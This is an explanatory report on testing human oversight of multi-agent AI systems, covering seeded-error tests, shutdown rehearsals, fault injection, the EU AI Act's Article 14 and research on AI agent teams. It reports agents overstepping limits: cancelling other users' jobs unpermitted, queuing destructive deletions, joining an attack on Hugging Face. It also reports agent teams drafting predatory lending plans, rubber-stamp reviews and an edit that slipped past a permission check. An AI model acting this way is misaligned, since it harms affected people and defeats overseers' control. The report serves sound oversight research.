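A power company can test its own reviewers, whereas nobody outside a government can easily check how far its leaders rely on a machine's advice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the system has a stop button and that the overseer has been trained. Researchers can also run an empirical test to measure whether overseers notice errors and step in. The checklist is cheap, but a company can tick every box without knowing whether its reviewers catch any errors. The empirical test needs people who know how to run experiments, and its results may not hold in another workplace.

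The power company could test its oversight in four steps.

| Step | What the testers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plant seeded errors among real requests at the normal workload | Catch rate, and share of harmless requests refused |
| 2 | Ask reviewers to reconstruct a finished multi-agent task | Time to understand, and missed hand-offs |
| 3 | Rehearse a shutdown | Time to full stop |
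| 4 | Inject faults between agents on a copy of the system | Time until someone notices, and how far the fault has spread by then |

Fault injection tests everything at once, so it works best after the company has fixed the problems that the simpler steps reveal.

### Planting errors among real requests

Suppose software sends 60 requests a day to the company's three reviewers. For 30 days, testers add one bad request a day without telling the reviewers which one it is. The software must block the bad request even if a reviewer approves it, as in Anthropic's permission-prompt study. It must also keep the request out of any records that the agents read, or they may react to a purchase that doesn't exist.

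Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a similar "forced error" mode in a non-binding guide, but only for test environments, because an error planted in a live system could lead to a real one. But reviewers who know they are in a test environment will probably take more care, so the measured catch rate will be too high. The company could plant mild errors in live work and plant dangerous ones, such as an order to disconnect a substation, only in a copy of the system.

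Testers should plant some errors during the evening peak and near the end of shifts, when reviewers are busy or tired. They also need to count how often reviewers refuse harmless requests, since a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted error.

The rate of seeded errors also affects the result. People miss more targets when targets are rare, as Wolfe's image-search experiment showed. If the testers planted 30 errors in one day, a third of the requests would be bad and the reviewers would probably do unusually well. One a day is more realistic. Continuing the programme all year also keeps the reviewers' working conditions the same as when the company measured them.

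### What 27 out of 30 proves

Suppose the reviewers catch 27 of the 30 seeded errors, a catch rate of 90%. The 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of how far chance could have distorted the result, runs from roughly 73% to 98%. If the true catch rate were 73%, the reviewers would catch 27 or more only about one time in 40, and if it were 98%, they would catch 27 or fewer about as rarely.

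If one in 1,000 of the company's 1,200 daily requests is dangerous, and the software passes all the dangerous ones to people, reviewers would see about 1.2 dangerous requests a day. If they catch 98% of these, they would let one through about every six weeks. They would let one through about every eight days at a 90% catch rate, and about every three days at 73%.

A larger test narrows the interval. If reviewers catch 270 of 300 errors, the interval is 86% to 93%, but at one error a day the test takes ten months. For the company to be 95% confident that the catch rate is at least 95%, its reviewers would need to catch 59 errors in a row.

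Results for individual reviewers are much less certain. If each of the three reviewers sees ten seeded errors, two might catch all ten and the third only seven. The interval for seven out of ten runs from 35% to 93%, so the company can't conclude that the third reviewer is worse than the others or justify disciplining anyone.

The total can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose 25 of the seeded errors are single oversized purchases, and the other five are interaction failures, groups of purchases that look reasonable one by one but would together overload the line. If the reviewers catch all 25 oversized purchases but only two of the five groups, they catch 27 of the 30 errors overall. Their catch rate for the interaction failures is only 40%, with an interval of 5% to 85%. The company should report each type of error separately.

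### Seeded errors in airport screening

Airports have used seeded errors for more than 20 years. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Once the screener has flagged or missed the artificial threat, the software displays a message revealing the test and its result. This gives screeners regular practice at finding things that almost never appear, and gives their employer a running record of how well they do.

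Hofer and Schwaninger studied these records in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005). They concluded that an airport has to pool a lot of data before it can judge one screener. They also recommended using a large library of images that represents the items screeners are supposed to find, and accounting for what makes some images harder than others, for instance the angle of the object or the clutter in the bag. Meuter and Lacherez used such records in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (2016), and found that screeners became less accurate during a stint if bags were arriving quickly. The power company could similarly use its own records to decide when reviewers need a break.

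Practice with inserted images doesn't guarantee success against people who are trying to get past a checkpoint. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US government testers had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. US airports were already using inserted images. The two kinds of test aren't directly comparable, because the undercover testers also had to get past body scanners and searches. But they could use methods that the designers of an image library hadn't thought of.

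### Why known errors say little about new failures

The confidence interval for a seeded-error test applies only to errors like the ones the testers planted. Interacting AI systems may fail in a way nobody at the company has imagined, and planting more oversized purchases will not show whether reviewers would notice such a failure.

Testers can at least make seeded errors resemble real failures. To imitate the cold evening, they would need to plant a set of purchases over several minutes, with matching forecasts and prices on every screen. A single request with an absurd number mostly tests whether the reviewer is paying attention. Near misses, incidents at other firms and suggestions from people who didn't design the system are good sources of ideas for seeded errors.

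Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted requests by some quirk of format. To check this, testers can use the same tool to create harmless requests. If reviewers can tell these from real requests, the format is revealing which requests are planted.

Another useful precaution is to leave some types of error out of the reviewers' training and use them only in tests. If reviewers catch 90% of familiar types and 50% of unfamiliar ones, 50% is the better guide to how they would handle a new failure. Even that may be too high, because the test only includes errors that somebody at the company could think of.

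### Reconstructing a finished task

In the second step, testers pick a finished job they have already traced by hand, such as one evening's electricity purchases. They give a reviewer the usual records and ask which agents took part, where the important figures came from and where any error entered. If most reviewers find only nine of the job's 12 hand-offs, the other three may be missing from the logs or hard to see on the screen. The company should then fix the software before blaming the reviewers.

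Some of the jobs should be ones that appeared to go well, because a reviewer who only investigates visible failures gets no practice at finding hidden ones. Passi and Singh describe scientific tasks that an agent seemed to have completed, until a closer look showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data.

Reading logs afterwards is easier than understanding an emergency as it happens, so testers should also replay a recorded evening at its original speed. They time how long the supervisor takes to correctly say which agents are involved and why imports are rising. The earlier estimate of a four-minute response allowed two minutes for this. If it takes 12, the whole response takes 14 minutes, which is too late because the line overloads after about 13, even if agents can revise their purchases only once a minute.

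### Rehearsing a shutdown and injecting faults

In a shutdown rehearsal, the time to full stop runs from the supervisor's order to the last action by any agent, which may come after the screen shows that everything has stopped. The company should record its slowest time as well as its typical one, and it shouldn't rely too heavily on a short run of successes. Even after ten successful rehearsals in a row, the procedure could plausibly fail about a quarter of the time.

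In fault injection, testers working on a copy of the system may delay a message between two agents, lose it, send it twice or change a figure in it, or they may cut off an agent halfway through a task. The staff on duty know that a test is coming, but not when it will happen or what the fault will be. Testers record how long it takes someone to notice, how many agents have acted on the fault by then, and whether the staff trace it to the right hand-off.

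In their companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend that organisations test how agents behave together, even if each has passed its own evaluation. They also describe advice from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, to simulate attacks on the outside services that agents depend on. The power company could, for example, simulate a weather feed that sends plausible but false temperatures.

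The company can't test everything. With five kinds of fault on each of the 780 links between its agents, there are 3,900 single faults and about 7.6 million pairs of faults. A sensible place to start is the data that all the agents share, because an error there can mislead all of them at once. Testing with the other five firms' agents is harder, since companies may not want rivals to learn how their agents behave. The market operator could run a joint test in which each firm sees only its own agents' results.

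Langer and colleagues point out that it is unclear how often such tests need repeating. At a minimum, the company should repeat them when a supplier changes the model behind an agent, because the new model may fail in different ways.

### Signs that oversight exists only on paper

A regulator or a new manager can learn a lot from ordinary records, such as the number of refusals, before running any test. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the power company should see about 36 dangerous requests a month. Even reviewers who caught only one in ten of these would almost certainly refuse at least one. A month without any refusals means either that the requests were much safer than the company assumed or that hardly anyone was checking them. Seeded errors can show which explanation is correct.

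A high approval rate is weaker evidence of poor oversight, because most requests may be safe. Research cited by Bengio and colleagues found that experienced users of Anthropic's agents let them act without asking more often than beginners do, but also interrupt them more often. An inspector should therefore count interruptions, questions and changes to requests as well as refusals.

Very short review times are harder to explain away. Most people need nearly a minute to read 200 words. If requests are that long and the typical review takes eight seconds, the reviewers aren't reading them.

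To find out whether reviewers can stop anything, an inspector can ask what happened the last time a reviewer refused a request. Perhaps a manager overruled the reviewer, or the agent sent the same request to a colleague who approved it. The inspector can also have a reviewer try to pause an agent from their own account during a rehearsal. A reviewer who can't do this is in a "moral crumple zone", an established term that Passi and Singh use for the position of people who are better placed to take the blame for a failure than to prevent it.

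Companies may not realise that their evidence is weak. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart shows who is responsible, but it doesn't show their workload, what information they have or whether they have the power to intervene.

None of these measures should become a target. If managers reward refusals, reviewers can refuse harmless requests to look diligent.

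### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has special rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including certain systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. It distinguishes between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it at work. A company that builds agents for its own use can be both.

Article 14 sets out the human oversight rules. The table summarises each clause, based on the European Commission's *Article 14*, and suggests evidence the power company could show a regulator.

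| Clause | What it requires | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | The design lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use | Results of all four test steps |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in intended use and foreseeable misuse | Catch rate for errors that could contribute to a blackout |
| 14(3) | Oversight fits the system's risks, autonomy and context; the provider builds it in, specifies measures for the deployer, or both | Written reasons for sending some requests to people and not others |
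| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits and detect anomalies | Time to understand, missed hand-offs |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Catch rate for seeded errors |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Accuracy when reconstructing a finished task |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Records of refusals and what followed |
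| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene or use a stop button or similar procedure that leaves the system in a safe state | Time to full stop, and the state of the grid afterwards |
| 14(5) | At least two people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control, among others | Not relevant to the power company |

The requirements in Article 14(4) apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate or maximum time to stop. The clause on automation bias is especially weak because it only requires awareness. A reviewer who knows about the bias can still approve a dangerous request, so evidence of awareness doesn't show that the review is effective.

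Most of Article 14 concerns what the provider must build or specify, while the European Commission's *Article 26* covers the deployer's duties. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A regulator could reasonably argue that a reviewer with 54 seconds per request lacks the necessary support.

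These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could start using a system in November 2027 and run it for years without these duties. It isn't obvious whether replacing the model behind an agent would count as a significant design change.

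### Where the rules fit several agents badly

The power company's agents might not count as high-risk. The Act covers AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Under the 2026 changes, a system used only for purposes such as performance optimisation or efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A supplier could describe a bidding agent as an optimisation tool, and on the cold evening no bidding agent malfunctions, because each one correctly follows the forecast it receives. A regulator who considers each agent separately might therefore conclude that none is high-risk, although together they can help cause a blackout.

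Article 14 also refers throughout to a single "high-risk AI system". If the company treats its 40 agents as 40 systems, each can have its own manual, monitoring screen and stop button, and all 40 can comply even though nobody can see or stop the group as a whole. If it treats them as one system, Article 14 gives much better protection, because it then requires overseers to understand how the agents interact and the stop procedure to leave the whole group in a safe state.

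Treating the agents as one system means somebody has to act as its provider. If the company combines agents from four suppliers, none of them has designed the combination. The amended Act helps a little, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The power company could take on the provider's role and use those agreements to find out how each agent is likely to fail.

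Article 14 does not, on any reading, give the company's supervisor power over the other five firms' agents. The electricity market's rules would have to grant that power.

The 2026 regulation mentions agents only in a list of technologies used to define what the bodies assessing AI systems are qualified to examine. It did not change Article 14.

Guidance from national authorities may also encourage companies to produce paperwork instead of evidence that their oversight works. Spain's AESIA lists 32 documents that a company could use to show compliance with the oversight rules. One of them, a set of manuals, describes the forced-error mode, but none records how many errors the reviewers caught.

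### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote its 2026 framework specifically for AI agents. The framework is voluntary, unlike the EU's law. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, organisations should decide under the framework which actions need a person's approval, and there are four reasons to require approval: the stakes are high, the action is irreversible, the agent is behaving unusually, or the action crosses a boundary the user has set.

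AESIA, by contrast, interprets the EU rules to mean that high-risk uses usually need a person to approve every action, however many there are. It concedes that this is often impossible. At the power company, people would have to review all 1,200 requests a day. The evidence on fatigue and rushed reviews favours Singapore's approach.

But Singapore's four triggers will still miss the purchases on the cold evening if the company applies them to one action at a time. The company could avoid this by making the earlier 600 MW threshold for total imports one of the boundaries.

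The framework does say that agents working together can produce unpredictable results and cascades, and that organisations should keep checking that a system works as intended after they start using it. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, the Singapore authority recommends running the kill switch on a separate layer that the agent can't tamper with. Article 14 is less specific, and a stop button that works only if the agent complies might satisfy it. A company in Europe could use Singapore's advice to design its oversight, but it would still have to satisfy Article 14 once that article applies.

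### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, so the policies give a false sense of security. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person if something goes wrong. This lets the agency keep using the algorithm without anyone having to fix it.

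In a related complaint, Manheim and Homewood say that the AI Act assumes human oversight is effective without giving evidence, and leaves standards bodies to work out what would make oversight meaningful.

One reply is to make the duties testable. Langer and colleagues accept that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and that a company can always claim afterwards that it chose the best one available. A minimum catch rate would make such claims much harder to defend. If the law set the minimum at 90%, the power company couldn't prove compliance by catching 27 errors out of 30, because its true rate could be as low as 73%. It would have to test more, improve its reviews or keep the agents out of use.

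Green would probably welcome much of this. He wants agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, which shifts the burden of proof away from the people the algorithm might harm. But he also wants them to justify using the algorithm at all, and to submit that justification to democratic review.

Testable duties don't meet this second demand, and a good test result could make the problem worse. A certificate showing "90%" may reassure the public about failures that nobody tested for. The test also doesn't assess whether the system itself is a good idea. If it is unwise to let six firms' agents compete for the same transmission line at high speed, skilled reviewers at one of the firms don't change that. A regulator would need to decide whether the arrangement is wise before looking at how well the reviewers do their job.

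## Comparing human oversight with controls on single agents

A power company could spend the money it pays human reviewers on making each agent more reliable. Better training, stricter testing, narrower permissions and automated checks work at machine speed and avoid the problem of reviewer fatigue. How far they can replace reviewers depends on how many failures start with a fault in a single agent, and on what reviewers catch that automated checks miss.

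### What safer agents achieve

Suppose each of the company's 40 agents has a 0.1% chance of a serious fault on any given day, and the faults are independent. The chance that at least one agent has a fault that day is

1 − 0.999^40 = 3.9%

The company can therefore expect a fault about every 25 days. Halving each agent's fault rate cuts the daily chance of a fault to 2.0%, or about one every 50 days. Cascades that start with an agent's mistake then become half as common, without extra work for reviewers.

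An automated check can also stop a faulty action before it does damage. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran.

Customer data suggest the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Among the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

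The 3.9% figure depends on the faults being independent. If all 40 agents run on the same model, one unusual input might cause them all to fail. In the extreme case, a fault occurs on only 0.1% of days, or about once in three years, but all 40 agents fail together. Testing the agents one at a time would give a fault rate of 0.1% in both cases.

The calculation also leaves out what happens after a fault. Suppose one fault in ten grows into a cascade, which makes the daily chance of a cascade 0.39%. Halving the fault rate would lower this to 0.20%. If the fault rate stayed the same but a limit on how quickly agents can react to each other allowed only one fault in 100 to grow, the chance would be 0.04%. Halving the fault rate and limiting reaction speed together would lower it to 0.02%.

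Some failures happen without a faulty agent. On the cold evening, the buying agents would have made the same purchases even with a fault rate of zero, because they relied on the same bad forecast.

### Teams that behave worse than single agents

Single-agent testing also relies on the assumption that agents that behave well alone will behave well in a group. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption, mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model.

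In all twelve tasks, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. In ten of them, the agents acted as consultants and wrote a proposal for a client whose goals invited misconduct. The researchers modelled these tasks on cases that US federal agencies had brought against real companies. In the other two, the agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

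One client was a bank that wanted more profit from customers, many of them poor, who kept extending their loans. A single agent refused to help target these customers and proposed fairer loans instead. A team of agents produced a plan to find them by postcode, along with paperwork to defend the practice to regulators.

With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. The ethics score for proposals measured how well they followed the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude's behaviour, and teams scored 2.92 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals also scored teams lower, at 0.38 on average against 0.72 for single agents on a scale from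 0 to 1.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent split each job into parts, and agents with narrow parts, such as financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole job. Some agents with broader roles objected by email, but the others ignored them and then left them off later emails.

Review by other agents didn't fix this. In the software teams, each piece of work needed another agent's approval, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and then approve it. In one case, an agent that had written a balanced method for ranking news approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation. Shen and colleagues write that such a reviewer creates "the appearance of oversight without its substance", a description that also fits a person who approves a request every eight seconds.

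The gap varies by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared for the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size for the news recommender. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for two OpenAI models, partly because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini agents working in teams often failed to send each other properly formatted emails.

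A defender of single-agent controls could reply that the teams only exposed weaknesses the agents already had. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that safe behaviour doesn't carry over from agents to groups, but concedes that none of the studies he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The defender would expect better training to eventually make teams safe too. The results for Opus 4.5 give this some support, but later models have not continued the trend.

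### Remedies for unsafe teams

Several of the same researchers tested five Claude models and a range of remedies in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). For the sepsis task, they asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. With 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients, no program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which mattered more.

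Each team had a project manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent's did, which means they missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

The models ranked differently on the news recommender, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from its model's capability or from how a team using that model did on another task.

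Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked, running each version about 30 times per model.

| Change to the team | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all agents | Helped two models on the sepsis task, but unreliable overall |
| Review by dedicated reviewers, other programmers or the manager | Did not reliably close it |
| The same reviews with instructions to focus on safety | Did not reliably close it |
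| A safety document written by the manager | Helped somewhat, but inconsistently |
| One programmer made responsible for safety, with authority to change any file | Often closed it, but not for every model |
| The safety document and the safety lead together | Closed it most reliably |

Even the combination left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short on the news recommender. Neither telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety nor telling them to report concerns to the manager closed the gap on the sepsis task.

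The likely explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents' programs caught about 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than the teams' programs. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The pattern was much weaker for the news recommender. The safety document seems to have worked differently, by making agents more cautious without making them test more.

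The safety lead was an AI agent, so the experiment doesn't show that a person would do as well. It does suggest that a human overseer needs responsibility for the whole result and the authority to change any part of it. A reviewer who approves one agent's requests doesn't have that responsibility or authority.

Another experiment helps to explain why agents review each other's work poorly. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents judge invented loan applications in turn. Agents using larger models agreed with each other more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors, while those using small models corrected about 20%. All of these models are weak by current standards, so the figures may not apply to today's agents.

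When the agents voted separately, their order no longer mattered, but a small model that combined the votes approved about 98% of all applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores. A larger model did better, approving 75% of low-credit applicants and 90% of high-credit ones. Bajaj and colleagues argue that safety depends on how agents are connected and not on the models, but this result suggests that both matter.

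### Agents that serve different people

The agents in those teams shared a goal, but the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each served a different user while drawing on the same resource, such as a clinic's calendar. The paper compares these groups with a single coordinating agent that served everyone.

In one set of scenarios, four to 16 researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Larger groups were also more passive. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 82% of agents took any action in groups of four, compared with 25% in groups of 16.

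Agents running on some models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, on average four to seven times per run. Opus 5's agents never did this. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results, so a supervisor who watched only the total would have missed what was happening to individual users.

Adding a lead agent improved the results for groups of every size. Groups of four and eight with a lead did better than the coordinator when instructed to rank jobs by value. In the clinic, simply giving every agent more specific instructions raised success with Opus 5 from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator. One instruction was not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day appointment.

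Changing each agent's instructions can therefore fix a group failure, but somebody has to see the group fail first to know which instructions to change. Such changes are also easier when one organisation runs the whole system. The power company can't instruct the other five firms' agents or appoint a lead for them, though the market operator could require common procedures.

### A proof that safe agents can be unsafe together

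Experiments can show only that particular groups behaved badly. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a general result using very simple imaginary agents.

Sender 1 sends the number 1 and stops. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it receives the number 1, and otherwise stops. Each is harmless alone, because Sender 1 never runs any program and nobody sends Receiver 1 its number. Together, they run the dangerous program. Sender 2 and Receiver 2 work the same way with the number 2.

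A regulator cannot write a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both agents are on the list. Sender 1 is safe with Receiver 2, because the numbers don't match, so both have to be on the list. Sender 2 is safe with Receiver 1 for the same reason, so those two have to be on it as well. But then Sender 1 and Receiver 1 are both approved, although they are dangerous together.

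Receiver 1 counts as harmless alone only because it gets no messages, but the argument about the list holds however the regulator tests the agents. A tester who sent Receiver 1 every number up to ten would find the danger. A cautious regulator could then ban all receivers, but this would also block harmless pairs, such as Sender 1 with Receiver 2. The proof therefore rules out a list that blocks every harmful pair and no harmless ones, but not a list that blocks some harmless pairs as a precaution. Real agents accept free text, so nobody can test them with every possible message.

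A second proof covers cases that even this kind of testing would miss. It splits a dangerous program into two harmless parts and gives one to each agent. The first agent runs its part and sends the result to the second, which uses it to run the other part. Neither agent runs a dangerous program, whatever messages it receives, so a perfect check on each agent would allow both parts. A rough equivalent at the power company would be one agent closing a power station for maintenance while another sells the stored electricity meant to replace it.

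Franco and Gershenson note that a single monitor with access to every agent's records would remove this blind spot, although it might still have trouble recognising the danger. Agents that belong to different firms usually have no such monitor. The proofs treat danger as a fixed set of forbidden programs, and show that unsafe combinations can exist without estimating how common they are.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that something similar can happen in practice. Franco and Gershenson compare the behaviour's apparent spread from agent to agent to that of an infection. Großmann quotes one of the agents, which noted that the attack was outside its task but added, "peers doing it. We should continue".

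### What people add to an automated check

In the permission-prompt study, 1,053 testers each saw one dangerous command. The results show how much hurried human reviewers add to a single-agent control such as Anthropic's automated check. The full breakdown can be calculated from figures that Anthropic published.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
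| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone blocked 937 commands, or 89.0%. People refused only six of the commands it allowed, so the two together would have blocked 943, or 89.6%.

If people's errors had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the check allowed, bringing the total to 90.5%. The difference between six and 16 is probably too large to be due to chance. Perhaps the commands that the check missed also looked harmless to people. A company that assumes independent errors will overestimate how much a second layer of review protects it.

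If one in 1,000 of the power company's 1,200 daily requests is dangerous, a check that blocks 89.0% of them lets one through about every 7.6 days. Adding reviewers who behave like the testers would extend that interval to 8.0 days, a poor return on the wages of several people.

Careful reviewers might add much more. If they refused 60% of the commands that the check allowed, about the rate in Yan's experiment, the two together would block 95.6%. The power company would then miss a dangerous request about every 19 days. But reviewers might refuse fewer than 60% of the commands that fool the check. They also couldn't read 1,200 requests a day with the care that Yan's participants gave to 18.

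The study is even less informative about rare disasters, because it counts every dangerous command equally. If one dangerous command in 1,000 could cause a catastrophe, a study of this size would include about one, which is far too few to estimate a catch rate. A reviewer who raises the overall catch rate by only half a percentage point could still be worth employing if the additional commands caught include a catastrophic one, but nobody knows whether they would.

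The study also didn't include any interaction failures, such as the 25 purchases of 45 MW. The overlap figures therefore don't measure how well supervisors notice that the purchases together exceed the line's limit, which is a different task from reviewing single commands.

### Tests in which the automated check did worse

The check's 89% catch rate applies to clearly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of the check on ambiguous requests. For example, a user might ask Claude to cancel "my stale job" when the system also listed similar jobs belonging to other people.

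Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. The check missed 81.0% of these 142 (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). One reason is that it didn't examine edits to files inside the project, since users can normally review and undo those later. When Claude couldn't find the usual command for a task, it sometimes edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored data, which bypassed the check even though Claude wasn't trying to avoid it.

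The check also did badly on the actions it examined, missing 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocking 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their results with the 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported for real use, because they deliberately chose difficult cases. Anthropic has also since improved the check. After the safety company Apollo Research tested it with artificial attacks, Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it protects, and its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

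This experiment had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have done better than the check. They might, because users often know which jobs are theirs, while the check has to infer this. But the prompt would have to show whose jobs the command would cancel.

Another weakness of many checks is that they judge a command by its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only temporary files, but in another it deletes the source code because a file it calls contains different instructions.

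Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated environment and records its effects. A model then checks whether the effects fit the user's request, and Caper undoes them if they don't. On tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside ordinary tools, 7.8% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of harmless versions of the same tasks. One of the six systems was Anthropic's check, but it was run with an OpenAI model making the decisions, so its results may differ from those of the product Anthropic sells.

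Human reviewers who see only the text of a command can also miss its effects, so a report of those effects would help them too. This method works best for actions that software can undo. Caper blocks outside network connections because it can't reverse anything that has already left the isolated environment. The power company likewise can't test a bid by placing it in the real market, but it could run all its agents' planned bids through a simulation of the grid before sending them. That would be a system-level control because it would test the bids' combined effect.

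### Which controls suit which failures

The ratings in this table are judgements, since the available experiments don't compare all three kinds of control on the same failures.

| Failure | Single-agent controls | Automated system-level controls | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One agent takes a dangerous action** | Strong if the action or its effects look dangerous | A shared stop can limit the damage | Useful for rare, irreversible actions; weak for routine prompts |
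| **Cascade** | Reduce the number of initial errors | Checks on shared data and limits on speed can stop or slow the spread | Useful for correcting the source, given time and independent evidence |
| **Miscoordination** | Weak, unless someone has already identified the clash | Strong: common procedures, fixed forms, a coordinator | Useful for choosing the common rule |
| **Conflict over a shared resource** | Weak: each agent may be acting sensibly | Strong: caps on the total, an agreed order of priority | Useful for setting priorities, but too slow for sudden surges |
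| **Collusion** | Weak if agents only react to each other's prices | Can flag suspicious patterns across the market | Useful for investigating and changing the rules |
| **No agent takes responsibility for safety** | Unreliable: models that behave well alone can still fail | A lead agent with authority and a written standard | Promising if one person is responsible for the whole result |
| **A failure nobody has foreseen** | Weak | Broad limits on speed, spending and totals can contain it | May recognise it, but unreliably |

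For dangerous single actions, the best combination is an automated check on every action and careful human review of the few that could do severe or irreversible harm. Having a person review ordinary commands too adds little protection and uses up attention needed for the serious ones.

Cascades call for all three kinds of control. Reliable agents make fewer errors, and speed limits slow the growth of the errors that remain. A person then has time to compare the agents' data with an independent source and correct it. The power company's supervisor has only 131 seconds without a speed limit, which is too little time to check and correct the data. If there is a speed limit but no person, the agents may keep trading on the wrong forecast, only more slowly.

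For miscoordination and conflict, an automated cap or common procedure should come first, because every agent may be working correctly, with no single bad action to refuse. People decide the procedure. In the power company's case, the market operator's software could cap total imports over the line, while people agree in advance which firms must cut back first.

Collusion usually leaves people more time to respond. The German petrol stations caused harm by charging higher prices over months and years, so a competition authority with data from the whole market could investigate at human speed. Safety training might stop agents from openly agreeing to fix prices, but agents can also push prices up without communicating, as the stations' programs did.

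When a group of agents shares one task, somebody should be responsible for the finished result and able to change any part of it. The best-tested version of this arrangement is a lead agent with a written safety standard. On high-stakes tasks, a company could have a person check the lead's work using tests that the agents didn't write.

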